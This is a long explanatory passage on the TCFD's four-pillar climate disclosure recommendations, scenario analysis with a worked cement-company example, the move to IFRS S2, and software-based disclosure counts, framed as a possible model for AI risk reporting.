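# The TCFD's Four-Part Disclosure Structure and Scenario Analysis as a Model for AI Risk Reporting

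## What the TCFD asked companies to report, and why it was built that way

The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) was a group of executives, investors and accountants who drew up a common way for companies to report on climate risk. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of financial authorities, set it up in December 2015, and the TCFD published its recommendations in June 2017. It asked companies for eleven pieces of information under four headings, usually called pillars: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. One of the eleven is how the company's strategy would hold up in different climate futures. The TCFD disbanded in October 2023, but its structure now underlies the international sustainability reporting standards, and others have borrowed it for nature loss and artificial intelligence.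 The structure is attractive for AI partly because the TCFD also had to deal with a risk that companies could not estimate from past data.

### Why the FSB wanted a task force

In April 2015 the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies, asked the FSB to look at how the financial sector could take account of climate change. The FSB brought officials and firms together that September. According to the FSB's *Proposal for a disclosure task force on climate-related risks* (2015), participants repeatedly raised the need for better information.

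The FSB saw three ways climate change could cost a bank, insurer or investor money. Floods and storms damage property and disrupt trade (physical risk). People who have suffered losses seek compensation from the companies they hold responsible, possibly decades later (liability risk). New policies or technologies cut the value of assets that depend on fossil fuels (transition risk). These risks mattered for financial stability because, if investors cannot tell which companies are exposed, prices can stay wrong for years and then correct all at once. The FSB hoped disclosure would make the adjustment smoother.

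The FSB cited an estimate that almost 400 disclosure schemes relating to climate or sustainability already existed. Some covered only emissions figures, others covered business strategy, and they were written for different readers. The FSB therefore told the TCFD not to add to them, and to work out what effective disclosure would consist of.

The FSB modelled the TCFD on the Enhanced Disclosure Task Force, a group of people who prepare, audit and read bank reports. That group produced a set of risk disclosures for banks in five months in 2012. The FSB said it had moved so fast because everyone involved already agreed on what the problem was and roughly what to do about it. There was no such agreement on climate, either about which risks mattered most or about which firms should report them.

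### Who wrote the recommendations

Mark Carney, then chair of the FSB and Governor of the Bank of England, announced the TCFD at the Paris climate conference. Michael Bloomberg, the founder of the financial data company Bloomberg LP and a former mayor of New York, chaired it. The FSB (2015) planned for about ten people to settle the scope by the end of March 2016 and for up to thirty to finish the work by the end of that year. But according to the TCFD's own history, 29 members began in January 2016, and the final report came about six months late.

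By then the TCFD had 32 members, including people from BlackRock, JPMorgan Chase, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, Swiss Re, Unilever, BHP Billiton, the oil company Eni, the four largest accounting firms and two credit rating agencies (TCFD, 2017). No members came from campaign groups or universities, though outside experts advised on scenarios. FSB staff attended as observers.

The TCFD's first consultation, in April 2016, drew 203 participants from 24 countries. A draft in December 2016 drew 306 questionnaire responses and 59 letters. Of the respondents, 45% were users of disclosures (the investors, lenders and insurers who read them) and 44% were preparers (the companies that write them). The TCFD also ran 128 industry interviews and five focus groups.

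### The four pillars and the eleven items

The TCFD calls its eleven items "recommended disclosures". The table shortens the wording in the TCFD's *Implementing the Recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures* (2021), the guidance that replaced an annex to the 2017 report. The last column shows whether a company may leave the item out if it judges the information immaterial.

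| Pillar | Item | What the company should report | Only if material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | a | How the board oversees climate risks and opportunities | No |
| Governance | b | What management does to assess and handle them | No |
| Strategy | a | The climate risks and opportunities it sees over the short, medium and long term | Yes |
| Strategy | b | Their effect on its business, strategy and financial planning | Yes |
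| Strategy | c | How resilient its strategy is under different climate scenarios, including one of 2°C or lower | Yes |
| Risk management | a | How it identifies and assesses climate risks | No |
| Risk management | b | How it manages them | No |
| Risk management | c | How this work fits into its overall risk management | No |
| Metrics and targets | a | The measures it uses to assess climate risks and opportunities | Yes |
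| Metrics and targets | b | Its greenhouse gas emissions (Scopes 1 and 2 and, if appropriate, Scope 3) and the related risks | Yes in 2017; since 2021, for Scope 3 only |
| Metrics and targets | c | Its targets and its performance against them | Yes |

Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own operations, Scope 2 covers those from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, from suppliers to customers. "Climate risks" covers physical and transition risks. The TCFD dropped the FSB's separate category for liability and put litigation under transition risk.

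Each item comes with guidance on what a good answer contains. This guidance ranges from one sentence for risk management c to several paragraphs for strategy b. For example, on board oversight, a company should consider explaining how often the board is told about climate issues and whether it weighs them when approving budgets, large investments and acquisitions. On risk identification, the important thing to explain is how the company ranks climate risks against its other risks.

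Strategy c, the resilience disclosure, is unusual because it calls for scenario analysis, which means working out how the company would fare in several plausible futures without forecasting which will happen. A 2°C scenario is a future in which the world holds warming to 2°C above pre-industrial levels. The TCFD included scenario analysis because efforts to limit climate change and adapt to it have no historical precedent, so a company cannot simply extend past trends.

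### Materiality

Information is material if leaving it out could change the decisions of a report's main readers. In most G20 countries, listed companies must already disclose material information in their annual financial filings. The TCFD told companies to judge climate information by the same test as everything else in those filings. It also warned them against deciding too early that a climate risk is immaterial just because it seems far off.

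The strategy pillar and most of the metrics pillar depend on this materiality test, but the governance and risk management pillars apply regardless. The TCFD justified this difference by arguing that climate risk affects nearly every industry, so investors cannot avoid it by diversifying, and that many investors want to know how a company is run before they interpret its results. During the consultation, some companies objected to putting anything in a filing without a materiality test, but the TCFD kept the requirement.

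The TCFD said that companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue in four groups of industries (energy; transportation; materials and buildings; agriculture, food and forest products) should consider publishing their strategy and metrics information even when they judge it immaterial, in an official report other than their financial filings. About 2,250 of roughly 15,000 organisations meet that threshold, and they account for over 90% of the Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions in the four groups.

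The five items that every company should answer, however, are under governance and risk management, and they cover who is responsible and what the procedures are. A company can decide that most of the items about what it has found and what it would do in a different future do not apply to it. It could therefore answer those five items in full and still give a reader almost no idea of how exposed it is.

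### Seven principles for a good answer

The TCFD adapted a set of principles from the earlier bank task force to describe what separates a useful disclosure from a useless one. A disclosure should:

1. stick to what is relevant to its readers;
2. cover the subject completely, in terms specific to the company;
3. be easy to follow and treat good and bad news evenly;
4. keep to the same methods and format from year to year;
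5. let readers compare the company with others in its industry or in an investor's portfolio;
6. rest on reliable, neutral information that someone could check;
7. come out promptly, at least once a year.

Under relevance, the TCFD tells companies to avoid boilerplate, but also suggests that they state when a much-discussed risk is not significant for them, so that readers know they considered it. Complete disclosure looks backwards as well as forwards, so that readers can check last year's expectations against what happened. Any scenario analysis should use the same data as the company's own investment decisions.

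The TCFD admits that its principles conflict. A company that changes its method to match its competitors' becomes more comparable to them but less consistent with its own past reports. Verification is even harder because statements about the future depend on management's judgement. The most the TCFD could ask was that readers be able to trace the assumptions back to their sources. It asked for internal controls much like those for financial reporting, but did not require an outside auditor to check the assumptions.

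### What the design choices gave up

The FSB cannot make law, and it specified from the start that the recommendations would be voluntary. This let companies begin at once under any country's rules, and it brought early backing. The FSB's *Recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures* (2017) counted more than 100 firms with statements of support at the launch, and by November 2022 there were over 4,000 supporters in more than 100 countries. But signing a statement of support was not the same as reporting, and nobody could make a company do either. A company that left out an item was supposed to give its reasons, but it could ignore that request too. The TCFD hoped that pension funds and other large investors would supply the pressure, but several of them told it that they did not want to become the "policing body".

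Preparers and users wrote the text together, which probably made it more practical than anything outsiders would have produced. It also gave the companies that would have to report a large say in how much work reporting would involve. Respondents asked for standard scenarios that every company would use. The TCFD found the idea appealing but not yet practical, because the available scenarios did not translate consistently from one industry to another. Others asked it to define short, medium and long term. It declined, since a sensible horizon depends on how long a company's assets last. When asset managers complained that a proposed measure of the emissions behind their investments moved with share prices, the TCFD replaced it with the average carbon intensity of the companies they hold. Each decision has a decent technical argument behind it, but the refusals on scenarios and time horizons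 leave those choices to the reporting company, which makes companies' reports harder to compare.

The TCFD's boldest choice was to ask for climate information in the annual financial filing, where the chief financial officer and the audit committee would probably review it. Companies had tended to put this information in separate sustainability reports or in answers to surveys. The TCFD also expected the change to bring together climate specialists and finance staff, who some preparers said barely spoke to each other. However, some organisations warned that statements about strategy could invite lawsuits, because the timing and size of climate effects are so uncertain. A careful lawyer would probably respond by making such statements vaguer, but the resilience disclosure needs them to be specific.

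The four pillars describe how almost any organisation runs itself, so a bank and a cement maker can both use them. This is presumably also why people keep applying them to new subjects. The trade-off of using a single structure for all sectors was that it had little technical content. The TCFD tried to fill this gap with supplementary guidance for banks, insurers, asset owners and asset managers, and for the four industry groups, which it selected by their emissions, energy use and water use. But in 2021 it withdrew its sample metrics for the industry groups because other standard-setters had more detailed ones and updated them regularly.

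The FSB had left open whether the audience for these reports should extend beyond investors, lenders and insurers. The TCFD decided that it should not, reasoning that these readers bear the financial consequences of their decisions. A TCFD report therefore covers how climate change may affect the company, and it covers the company's effect on the climate only where that effect might cost the company money. The 2021 guidance gives the example of a company with high emissions in a country whose government is not expected to impose binding limits on them. Such a company may conclude that the financial impact on it is minimal.

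### From voluntary text to standard

In mid-2021 the G7 and then the G20 pledged support for disclosure rules based on the TCFD's recommendations. That October the TCFD issued revised guidance, which kept the four pillars and eleven items but called for more detail under them. The TCFD now asked companies to report actual financial effects, interim targets where they have long-term ones, and, if they have committed to cut emissions, the main points of their plan for moving to a low-carbon economy (their "transition plan"). It also asked them to disclose Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions whether or not these are material, though a few members of the task force would have preferred to keep the materiality condition.

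In November 2021 the IFRS Foundation, whose accounting standards much of the world uses, announced the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which issued its first two standards in June 2023. IFRS S1 covers sustainability reporting in general, including where and when a company reports and how it deals with judgements and errors (IFRS Foundation, *Making the transition from TCFD to ISSB*). IFRS S2 covers climate. The FSB described the standards as the culmination of the TCFD's work, and the IFRS Foundation (2023) said that companies applying them would also meet the TCFD recommendations. The TCFD published its last status report on 12 October 2023 and disbanded, and the IFRS Foundation took over monitoring companies' progress.

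IFRS S2 kept the TCFD's eleven items almost intact. Most of the changes listed in the IFRS Foundation's *Comparison IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures with the TCFD recommendations* (2023) add detail, such as how a board's terms of reference reflect its climate duties or whether a third party has validated a target. But two loosen the requirements. Emissions, including Scopes 1 and 2, are again subject to materiality, and IFRS S2 drops the TCFD's "2°C or lower" scenario without naming another. A company must instead explain which scenarios it chose and whether one of them matches the latest international climate agreement. It must also describe its main areas of uncertainty and its capacity to adjust its strategy, which the TCFD had not specified. Smaller companies get some relief, because their analysis need only be in proportion to their circumstances and use information available "without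 undue cost or effort".

An ISSB standard isn't binding until a country adopts it, and counts of adopters differ in what they include. The IFRS Foundation (2025) counted 36 jurisdictions in June 2025, including those still finalising their plans. S&P Global (2026) counted 35 that had adopted the standards by 22 July 2026. In October 2026, TriplePundit's *Support for Global Sustainability Reporting Standards is Growing* (2026) reported that close to 50 had at least taken steps towards adoption. Asia Pacific is ahead of other regions, according to research by the accountancy body ACCA, reported the same month in Umesh's *Asia Pacific leads adoption of sustainability reporting standards, finds ACCA* (2026).

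Countries that adopted the standards also did so to different degrees. Chile, Malaysia, Nigeria and Singapore adopted them unchanged, while Australia removed the references to industry-specific climate metrics. From 2028, listed companies in Britain will have to report direct emissions or explain why they have not. Brazil was among the first to make reporting compulsory but switched to "comply or explain" in June 2026. China moved furthest from the original design. It favours double materiality, under which a company considers its effects on people and the planet as well as their effects on it. This reopens the question of who the reports are for, which the TCFD had settled.

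The United States and the European Union have both pulled back. TriplePundit describes a full-scale roll-back in the US, where the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024 and stopped defending it in court a year later. The EU has its own reporting law, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which also uses double materiality. Its efforts to simplify that law left many companies unsure what they had to report. In April 2026, EU regulators proposed closer alignment with the ISSB standards, but dropped the idea within weeks after French business and banking groups, among others, feared that financial topics would take priority over the rest. TriplePundit argues that the turmoil in both places helped the ISSB, because companies wanted one workable framework and other governments could adopt it without seeming to side with the US or the EU.

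### The documents that AI companies publish

AI has its own reporting documents, which developed separately from the TCFD's recommendations. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A safety framework is such a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it watches for and what it will do when they appear. It usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. A common threshold is the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. A system card is published with a particular model and describes its tests, limits and safeguards. A risk report assesses the dangers that a developer's models pose at a given time, along with the safeguards in place. These documents are not financial filings, and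 they deal mostly with harm to people outside the company, whereas the TCFD built its eleven items around harm to the company itself.

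## How scenario analysis works, in words and in numbers

The resilience disclosure is probably the most useful part of the TCFD's structure for AI risk reporting, because the TCFD wrote it for a future that past data cannot predict. Companies prepare this disclosure using scenario analysis, a planning method that Royal Dutch Shell brought into business in the early 1970s. The main instructions for applying it to climate are in two TCFD documents, *The Use of Scenario Analysis in Disclosure of Climate-Related Risks and Opportunities* (2017), which is a technical supplement to the recommendations, and the longer *Guidance on Scenario Analysis for Non-Financial Companies* (2020).

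### What counts as a scenario

A scenario is a hypothetical path from today to a particular outcome, with an explanation of how the world got there. The company does not have to think the scenario likely. A forecast, by contrast, usually extends past trends to the single most probable future. A sensitivity analysis changes one assumption and recalculates the result, while a scenario changes several things together, for reasons that must be stated.

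The TCFD wanted scenarios to be plausible, distinct, internally consistent, and relevant to the company's decisions, and to challenge what its managers already believe. Distinctness is easy to get wrong. A company with two scenarios tends to read them as the good one and the bad one, and a company with three tends to treat the middle one as the real forecast and build a high and a low version around it. In 2020, the TCFD therefore suggested using three or four scenarios and thought four might avoid the problem, though the recommendation itself only asks for "different" scenarios.

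All of these are exploratory scenarios, which start from the present and branch into different possible futures. A company that has promised net-zero emissions by 2050 may also work backwards from that target to see what it would have to do. That helps with planning, but it doesn't test whether the company would cope if events turned out differently.

### The 2°C scenario

The TCFD singled out 2°C because governments had already committed to it. This made it a reference scenario, one that all reporters are asked to use so that readers can compare the results. It is also a demanding test for a company that sells coal or cement, since tighter limits on warming generally bring more transition risk. Physical risk increases with warming, so a company with factories on a flood plain will learn more from a 4°C scenario. In 2020 the TCFD suggested using 1.5°C as the "2°C or lower" scenario, partly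 because governments and investors had started to aim for it.

A 2°C scenario is a weaker basis for comparison than it looks, because it fixes the temperature but not the emissions path. The 2020 guidance charts many paths to 2°C, based on 408 published scenarios. Governments might raise carbon prices steadily from now on, do nothing for a decade and then raise them abruptly, or rely on technology that removes CO2 from the air. Two cement makers could both truthfully report using a 2°C scenario after testing themselves against very different carbon prices.

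Most global scenarios assume an orderly path, in which governments coordinate their policies and the climate changes smoothly. The TCFD told companies to be cautious about this assumption and to consider disorderly scenarios, in which policy is late or uncoordinated and the climate system shifts suddenly.

### From drivers to signposts

A hypothetical cement maker would start its scenario analysis with a decision it has to make, such as whether to refit its kilns. It would then pick a time horizon, which should be long enough for important changes to happen and to cover the working life of its main assets. This often means looking further ahead than the company's normal plans do.

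The next step is to identify the drivers, which are outside forces with a lasting influence on the answer. The TCFD suggests looking for social, technological, economic, environmental and political drivers. The cement maker might list the carbon price, demand for new buildings, the cost of capturing CO2 at the kiln, the tax on imported cement, and flooding at its quarries. Some of these are fairly predictable. The scenarios should differ on the drivers that are both important and uncertain.

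The company then works out how the drivers would interact and writes each scenario as a story. Suppose that in one future, governments set a high carbon price and tax imported cement at the same rate. In another, the carbon price is just as high but imports are exempt, so foreign producers undercut the company. The company can raise its prices in the first future but barely at all in the second. A table of carbon prices would miss this difference, which is a good reason to write the story before doing the calculations.

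The TCFD told companies not to "rush to quantification." It suggested that they start with the direction and rough size of each effect, and build detailed models once they understand what they are modelling. But it regarded numbers as a necessary goal for more experienced companies, partly because investors expect them.

Once the scenarios are written, managers ask how their current strategy would perform in each one and what they could change. They generally prioritize options that help in several scenarios over options that help in only one.

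The last step is to name signposts, indicators that show which scenario is arriving. The TCFD's examples include carbon prices, the cost of battery technologies and the frequency of floods. The cement maker might watch for legislation on import taxes. Signposts only work if the information is reliable and someone checks it regularly. The scenarios also go out of date, and companies generally update them every one to four years.

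The company should then publish enough for an outsider to follow its reasoning: the scenarios and their time frames, the drivers and assumptions, what the scenarios imply for its strategy, and how resilient management thinks that strategy is. On carbon prices alone, the TCFD lists several assumptions worth disclosing, such as how the price changes over time, which regions and industries pay it, and whether everyone pays the same. It also asks companies to explain how much their results depend on such assumptions. Companies worry about giving away secrets, but the TCFD wanted them to start by asking "What should we withhold?" and to disclose the rest.

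### A worked example

The cement maker emits 2 million tonnes of CO2 a year and earns $300m in annual profit. It expects to pass half of any carbon cost on to customers through higher prices. What it loses is:

loss = emissions × carbon price × (1 − share passed on)

At $75 a tonne, this comes to 2 million × $75 × 0.5, or $75m. The table also shows what happens if the company can pass on only 20%.

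| Carbon price per tonne | Loss if it passes on 50% | Share of profit | Loss if it passes on 20% | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20m | 7% | $32m | 11% |
| $75 | $75m | 25% | $120m | 40% |
| $140 | $140m | 47% | $224m | 75% |

Suppose the company publishes its emissions, its profit and the three carbon prices, and says that its strategy is resilient, but withholds the pass-through rate. A reader can work out that the full bill at $140 is $280m, or 93% of profit, but the company's own share could be anything from zero to the whole amount. The reader therefore can't tell whether the company is more exposed than a competitor with the same emissions, and nobody can check in five years whether the assumed rate was accurate.

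If the company also published its loss, a reader could calculate the rate by division. But the reader still wouldn't know the reasons for the rate, which matter because 50% might be realistic only with an import tax.

Testing three carbon prices with everything else held fixed is, strictly speaking, a sensitivity analysis. It becomes a scenario analysis when the pass-through rate and the demand for cement change along with the price, and the analyst explains why.

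### Choosing a strategy without probabilities

A home insurer can use decades of fire claims to estimate how likely each outcome is, multiply by the cost and add up the results. But the carbon price in 2040 depends on elections, inventions and treaties, and nobody has a record of similar cases from which to estimate probabilities. Decision theorists speak of deep uncertainty when experts cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities of outcomes or, in some definitions, on how to value those outcomes. Much of climate economics fits this description, and the future abilities of AI models probably do too.

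Under deep uncertainty, analysts usually look for a robust strategy, one that performs acceptably across a wide range of futures even if it is the best choice in few of them. Looking for the strategy with the best average result makes little sense, because people will disagree about how to take the average.

Suppose the cement maker could halve its emissions by refitting its kilns at a cost of $30m a year, and that it still passes on half of its carbon costs.

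| Carbon price per tonne | Yearly cost with old kilns | Yearly cost with refitted kilns | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20m | $40m | Old kilns, by $20m |
| $75 | $75m | $67.5m | Refit, by $7.5m |
| $140 | $140m | $100m | Refit, by $40m |

The refit pays for itself at any price above $60. If the managers agreed on probabilities, they could calculate the expected price and check whether it is above $60. If they don't agree, they can compare how badly each choice could turn out relative to the other. The refit is more robust by this test, because it costs at most $20m a year more than keeping the old kilns, while keeping them could cost $40m more than refitting.

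They could also set a limit on losses. If the company could not survive losing more than $120m a year, its losses with the old kilns would exceed that limit at $140, while its losses with the refitted ones would stay within it in all three scenarios.

Whether the refit pays for itself also depends on the pass-through rate. If the company can pass on only 20%, the refit pays for itself above $37.50. So a reader who doesn't know the rate can't judge whether the company's decision is sensible, let alone how exposed the company is.

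The method's weakness is that its answer depends on which scenarios the company includes. Without the $140 scenario, the old kilns cost at most $7.5m more than the alternative, while the refit costs up to $20m more, so the recommendation switches from the refit to the old kilns. The company can get this result without falsifying any numbers. The temptation to leave out such a scenario seems to me too obvious to ignore, and it is the best argument for making every company include at least one demanding scenario.

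The TCFD described robustness differently in two documents. Its 2017 supplement treats it as the ability to tolerate disruption and stay effective in most conditions, which fits deep uncertainty well. Its 2020 guidance defines it as the probability that a business will not cross some undesirable threshold, but under deep uncertainty there is no agreed probability to report.

A company may also be able to delay the decision. The TCFD recommends adaptive strategies, which a company changes as it learns more, and cites a 1996 paper on them by Lempert, Schlesinger and Bankes, *When we don't know the costs or the benefits*. The cement maker could keep its old kilns and refit them when the carbon price looks likely to pass $60. But if a refit takes five years, the company needs an indicator that gives five years' warning, which the carbon price itself may not provide.

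### The case for words

Narrative scenarios can cover major effects that models leave out. According to The Regulatory Review's *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change* (2026), one common method of projecting climate damages ignores sea level rise and deaths from climate change. Another ignores deaths from wildfire smoke and any effect on economic growth. A port operator that relied on the first method would miss the risk from rising seas, but it could describe its docks flooding in a narrative scenario without an economic estimate of the damage.

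Narratives are also quicker to produce. One large multinational told the TCFD that two full-time staff spent one to three months writing scenarios, and that quantifying them took another two to twelve months. Managers may also pay more attention to a story. Lendlease, an Australian property group, made a short video for each of its four scenarios and ran workshops for over 200 senior leaders. The company said this led to new targets and changed its long-term planning, although a firm writing a case study for the TCFD's guidance was unlikely to report a failure.

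This kind of engagement matters because many companies start with little experience. *Shifting the focus of sustainability accounting from impacts to risks and dependencies* (O'Dwyer and Unerman, 2020) noted that scenario planning was not common in every industry, and that companies that used it tended to model financial scenarios. *Climate Scenario Analysis* (Charnock, 2021), a study for Britain's accounting regulator, drew on interviews with 44 people at 16 companies. It found that a company's first attempt mostly built up skills and identified which effects to look at, and that putting numbers on those effects came later. Teams often stopped once they had a list of risks and ways to reduce them, without going on to change the company's strategy.

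Outsiders can do very little with narratives. If the cement maker writes that "strong climate policy would put pressure on margins, which we would partly offset through pricing", the sentence fits a 7% loss of profit as well as a 75% loss. The company could publish it every year and never be proved wrong. It could also write only stories in which it does well. Investors tend to see companies' own scenarios as less transparent and harder to compare than public ones.

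### The case for numbers

Numbers fix most of this. A reader who has the cement maker's emissions, carbon price and pass-through rate can redo the calculation, replace an assumption they disagree with, and compare the result with another company's. They can also check later which assumptions failed. To give even a rough figure, the company has to decide whether a risk is closer to $20m or $200m, which it can avoid doing in prose.

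The TCFD acknowledged in 2017 that the many variables and methods involved would make it difficult to compare companies directly. In 2020 it said that companies should concentrate on explaining their assumptions and methods, since each has to fit its scenarios to its own circumstances. Some companies tried to make comparison easier. The World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), a business group, brought together 12 companies that produce or use a lot of energy, which led to the WBCSD's *Climate Scenario Analysis Reference Approach* (2023).

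Scale is also a problem. Researchers built the main public scenarios for governments, so they may give a future energy mix for a whole region but not the demand for one company's cement. Charnock found that linking global scenarios to effects on a particular business was a key challenge. Utilities and financial firms coped best because they had scenarios made for their own industries. Companies in other industries have to add their own assumptions to the model's, and the final figure can look much more precise than it is.

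A more serious objection is that the models themselves may be wrong in the same direction. Many of them rely on a damage function, a formula that converts changes in the climate into lost economic output. Some of these formulas produce a loss of only 2% of GDP from 3°C of warming, according to Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk*, a summary of a report on them. In the report's foreword, Mark Campanale argues that the formulas mislead pension funds. The formulas assume that damage rises smoothly with temperature, which leaves out tipping points (thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly and perhaps irreversibly), and that the economy keeps growing at 3% a year whatever happens. Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries has made a similar criticism of the models that financial firms use. If these critics are right, a company could calculate everything correctly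 and still conclude that a much hotter world would hardly affect it.

### The retracted *Nature* study

Central banks tried to fix this and ran into a different problem. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and supervisors, publishes some of the best-known climate scenarios for the financial sector. In November 2024 it adopted a new damage function from a study that Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz had published in *Nature* that April. NGFS (2024) reported that projected losses rose significantly as a result. According to Altiorem, the estimated loss at 3°C by the end of the century rose from between 7% and 14% of global GDP to around 30%.

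In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques of the study. One showed that leaving out Uzbekistan, whose economic data contained errors, changed the global results a surprising amount. The other argued that regions of the same country are not independent of each other, so the study had less evidence than it seemed to and understated its uncertainty. The authors revised their analysis, and their estimate of the loss by 2050 fell from 19% of global GDP to 17%, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*.

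That is a small change, but *Nature* decided that the revisions went beyond a correction. The authors retracted the study on 3 December 2025 and said they would submit a new version for peer review, according to their institute's statement, *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (PIK, 2025). Retraction Watch reported that other papers had cited the study 168 times by then.

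On the same day, NGFS (2025) told users to consider the retraction when interpreting its long-term scenarios. The retraction did not affect results that did not use the study's loss estimates, including most of those on transition risk and all of the short-term scenarios. NGFS promised an updated method for its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026, and said a new independent scientific committee would advise on them. It also repeated that even the higher estimates left out sea level rise and tipping points.

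Climate damages may still be large. The EDHEC Climate Institute used different data, without the Uzbekistan problem, and estimated losses of the same order of magnitude. But according to a critique published by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, the study added up delayed effects in a way that exaggerates the damage. Other critics think that nearly all such models are too optimistic. This is an example of deep uncertainty, because the experts disagree about the model itself, and no single company will settle the disagreement by calculating more carefully.

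The episode supports both sides of the debate. Outsiders found the error, traced it to one country and measured its effect within 16 months. They could do this only because the study's method and data were open to inspection, and they could not have done it with a narrative. However, everyone who used the new NGFS loss estimates took on the same error at once. A shared scenario makes companies easier to compare, but it also exposes them all to the same mistakes. The Regulatory Review recommends that banks draw on a pool of projections instead of a single study, which would reduce this risk but make their results somewhat harder to compare.

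### What IFRS S2 requires

The ISSB's climate standard, IFRS S2, allows scenario analysis in words or in numbers. It requires a company to use scenario analysis when assessing its resilience, which the TCFD could only recommend. The depth of the analysis depends on the company's exposure, skills and resources, so a small software firm could reasonably stop at a few written scenarios, while a large oil company would find that much harder to justify. This seems sensible, since modelling is only worth its cost where the risk is large, and companies can move from words to numbers as they get better at the analysis.

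IFRS S2 is less satisfying on the choice of scenarios, because it does not prescribe any, not even the TCFD's 2°C scenario. This probably makes disclosures only a little less comparable, since 2°C scenarios could already assume many different carbon prices. But the TCFD's rule also made companies consider a future that many of them would have preferred to ignore. Under IFRS S2, the cement maker could drop its $140 scenario and keep its old kilns. If none of its remaining scenarios matched the latest international climate agreement, it would have to disclose that, but investors would have to ask what the dropped scenario would have shown.

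## Counts of how many companies disclosed each item

Most large companies now publish their greenhouse gas emissions, but few explain how their strategy would hold up under different climate scenarios. The IFRS Foundation's *Progress on Corporate Climate-related Disclosures* (2024), which appears to be the most recent large count covering all eleven TCFD items, examined 3,814 listed companies. In fiscal 2023, 63% disclosed their emissions and 11% disclosed the resilience of their strategy. While 82% disclosed at least one item and 44% at least five, only 2–3% disclosed all eleven.

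The IFRS Foundation took over this counting from the TCFD, which had published six status reports. For the last one, *Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures 2023 Status Report*, the TCFD used software to review more than 19,000 documents from 1,365 companies, which would have taken thousands of hours by hand. The IFRS Foundation used the same software.

### How the software decides that a company has disclosed something

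Bloomberg LP, whose founder chaired the TCFD, built the software. Experts defined each of the eleven items and trained people to label passages from company reports using these definitions. A language model then learned from the labels.

The software extracts the paragraphs and tables from a company's financial filings, annual reports, sustainability reports and similar documents. A filter picks out passages that contain certain keywords and phrases, and the model checks whether each passage matches any of the items. The company counts as having disclosed an item for the year if even one paragraph in any of the documents matches it.

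This standard is easy to meet. One of the filter's phrases for board oversight is "Board of Directors also oversees climate-related issues". A paragraph that added little to that sentence could probably earn the credit, although the TCFD's guidance suggests saying much more. Both organisations say they did not design the review to assess the quality of disclosures, and the IFRS Foundation warns readers not to infer it from the results.

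The software also makes mistakes. The TCFD tested it on passages that people had labelled, then calculated an F1 score for each item. This score, which is at most 1, combines precision (the share of flagged passages that match) with recall (the share of matching passages that the software finds). The software scored 0.90 on targets, 0.88 on emissions and 0.69 on resilience, but only 0.38 on the effect of climate change on the business.

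For every item except the list of risks and opportunities, the TCFD tuned the software so that precision and recall were equal, which makes both equal to the F1 score. So about six in ten of the passages that the software flagged as describing an effect on the business did not describe one, and it missed about six in ten of those that did. The people who labelled the passages scored only 0.53 on this item when the TCFD compared them with its experts, so the definition itself is presumably hard to apply.

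Some of these errors probably cancel out in the totals, but the rate for that item is much less reliable than the rate for emissions. The errors may also overstate disclosure by companies that publish a lot. The software reviewed about seven documents per company for fiscal 2023, and each extra paragraph is another chance of a false match.

The count is too harsh in other ways. The software doesn't account for materiality, so a company that reasonably left out an item as immaterial looks the same as one that ignored the request. It also reads only English, so the samples leave out companies that report only in other languages.

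### The rates for all eleven items

The table gives the percentage of companies that disclosed each item. The TCFD and the IFRS Foundation used different samples, so only figures from the same sample can be compared over time.

| Item | TCFD sample, 2020 | TCFD sample, 2022 | IFRS Foundation sample, 2022 | IFRS Foundation sample, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance a: board oversight | 39% | 64% | 48% | 55% |
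| Governance b: management's role | 23% | 44% | 31% | 34% |
| Strategy a: risks and opportunities | 36% | 62% | 34% | 38% |
| Strategy b: effect on the business | 26% | 43% | 33% | 37% |
| Strategy c: resilience | 4% | 11% | 9% | 11% |
| Risk management a: identifying risks | 14% | 36% | 25% | 28% |
| Risk management b: managing risks | 19% | 39% | 30% | 34% |
| Risk management c: fit with overall risk management | 11% | 25% | 16% | 18% |
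| Metrics and targets a: measures used | 58% | 71% | 46% | 54% |
| Metrics and targets b: emissions | 50% | 66% | 53% | 63% |
| Metrics and targets c: targets | 42% | 66% | 48% | 53% |

In 2020, the three metrics and targets items already had the highest disclosure rates. Disclosure of board oversight, climate-related risks, and targets then grew fastest. Strategy resilience had the lowest disclosure rate every year.

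This order does not follow the TCFD's materiality rules, which asked every company to disclose the governance and risk management items. In 2023, no more than 34% of companies disclosed any one of the three risk management items. Companies probably began with information they already had. Many earlier disclosure schemes asked for emissions, but few companies had needed to explain how climate risk fits into their overall risk management.

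Resilience was also the least disclosed item in every industry the IFRS Foundation examined. Energy companies had the highest disclosure rate at 18%, while the rate was 7% for banks and for technology and media companies. Among regions, Europe had the highest rate at 22%, and Latin America and the Caribbean had the lowest at 4%. The rates are low at least partly because the item is difficult. In a 2022 TCFD survey of more than 200 companies, nearly 90% rated it somewhat or very difficult. Because only 11% of companies overall disclosed resilience, at most 11% could have disclosed all eleven items.

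Banks disclosed emissions less often than average, but 27% of them explained how climate risk fits into their overall risk management, compared with 18% of all companies. The IFRS Foundation suggests that this is because financial regulators strongly emphasize risk management.

An item counts as disclosed if one matching paragraph appears anywhere, so a company could be credited with all eleven items without mentioning climate in its annual financial filing. The TCFD wanted the information in that filing, but in fiscal 2023 companies were about twice as likely to put it in a climate or sustainability report.

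### Why the figure fell from 58% to 44%

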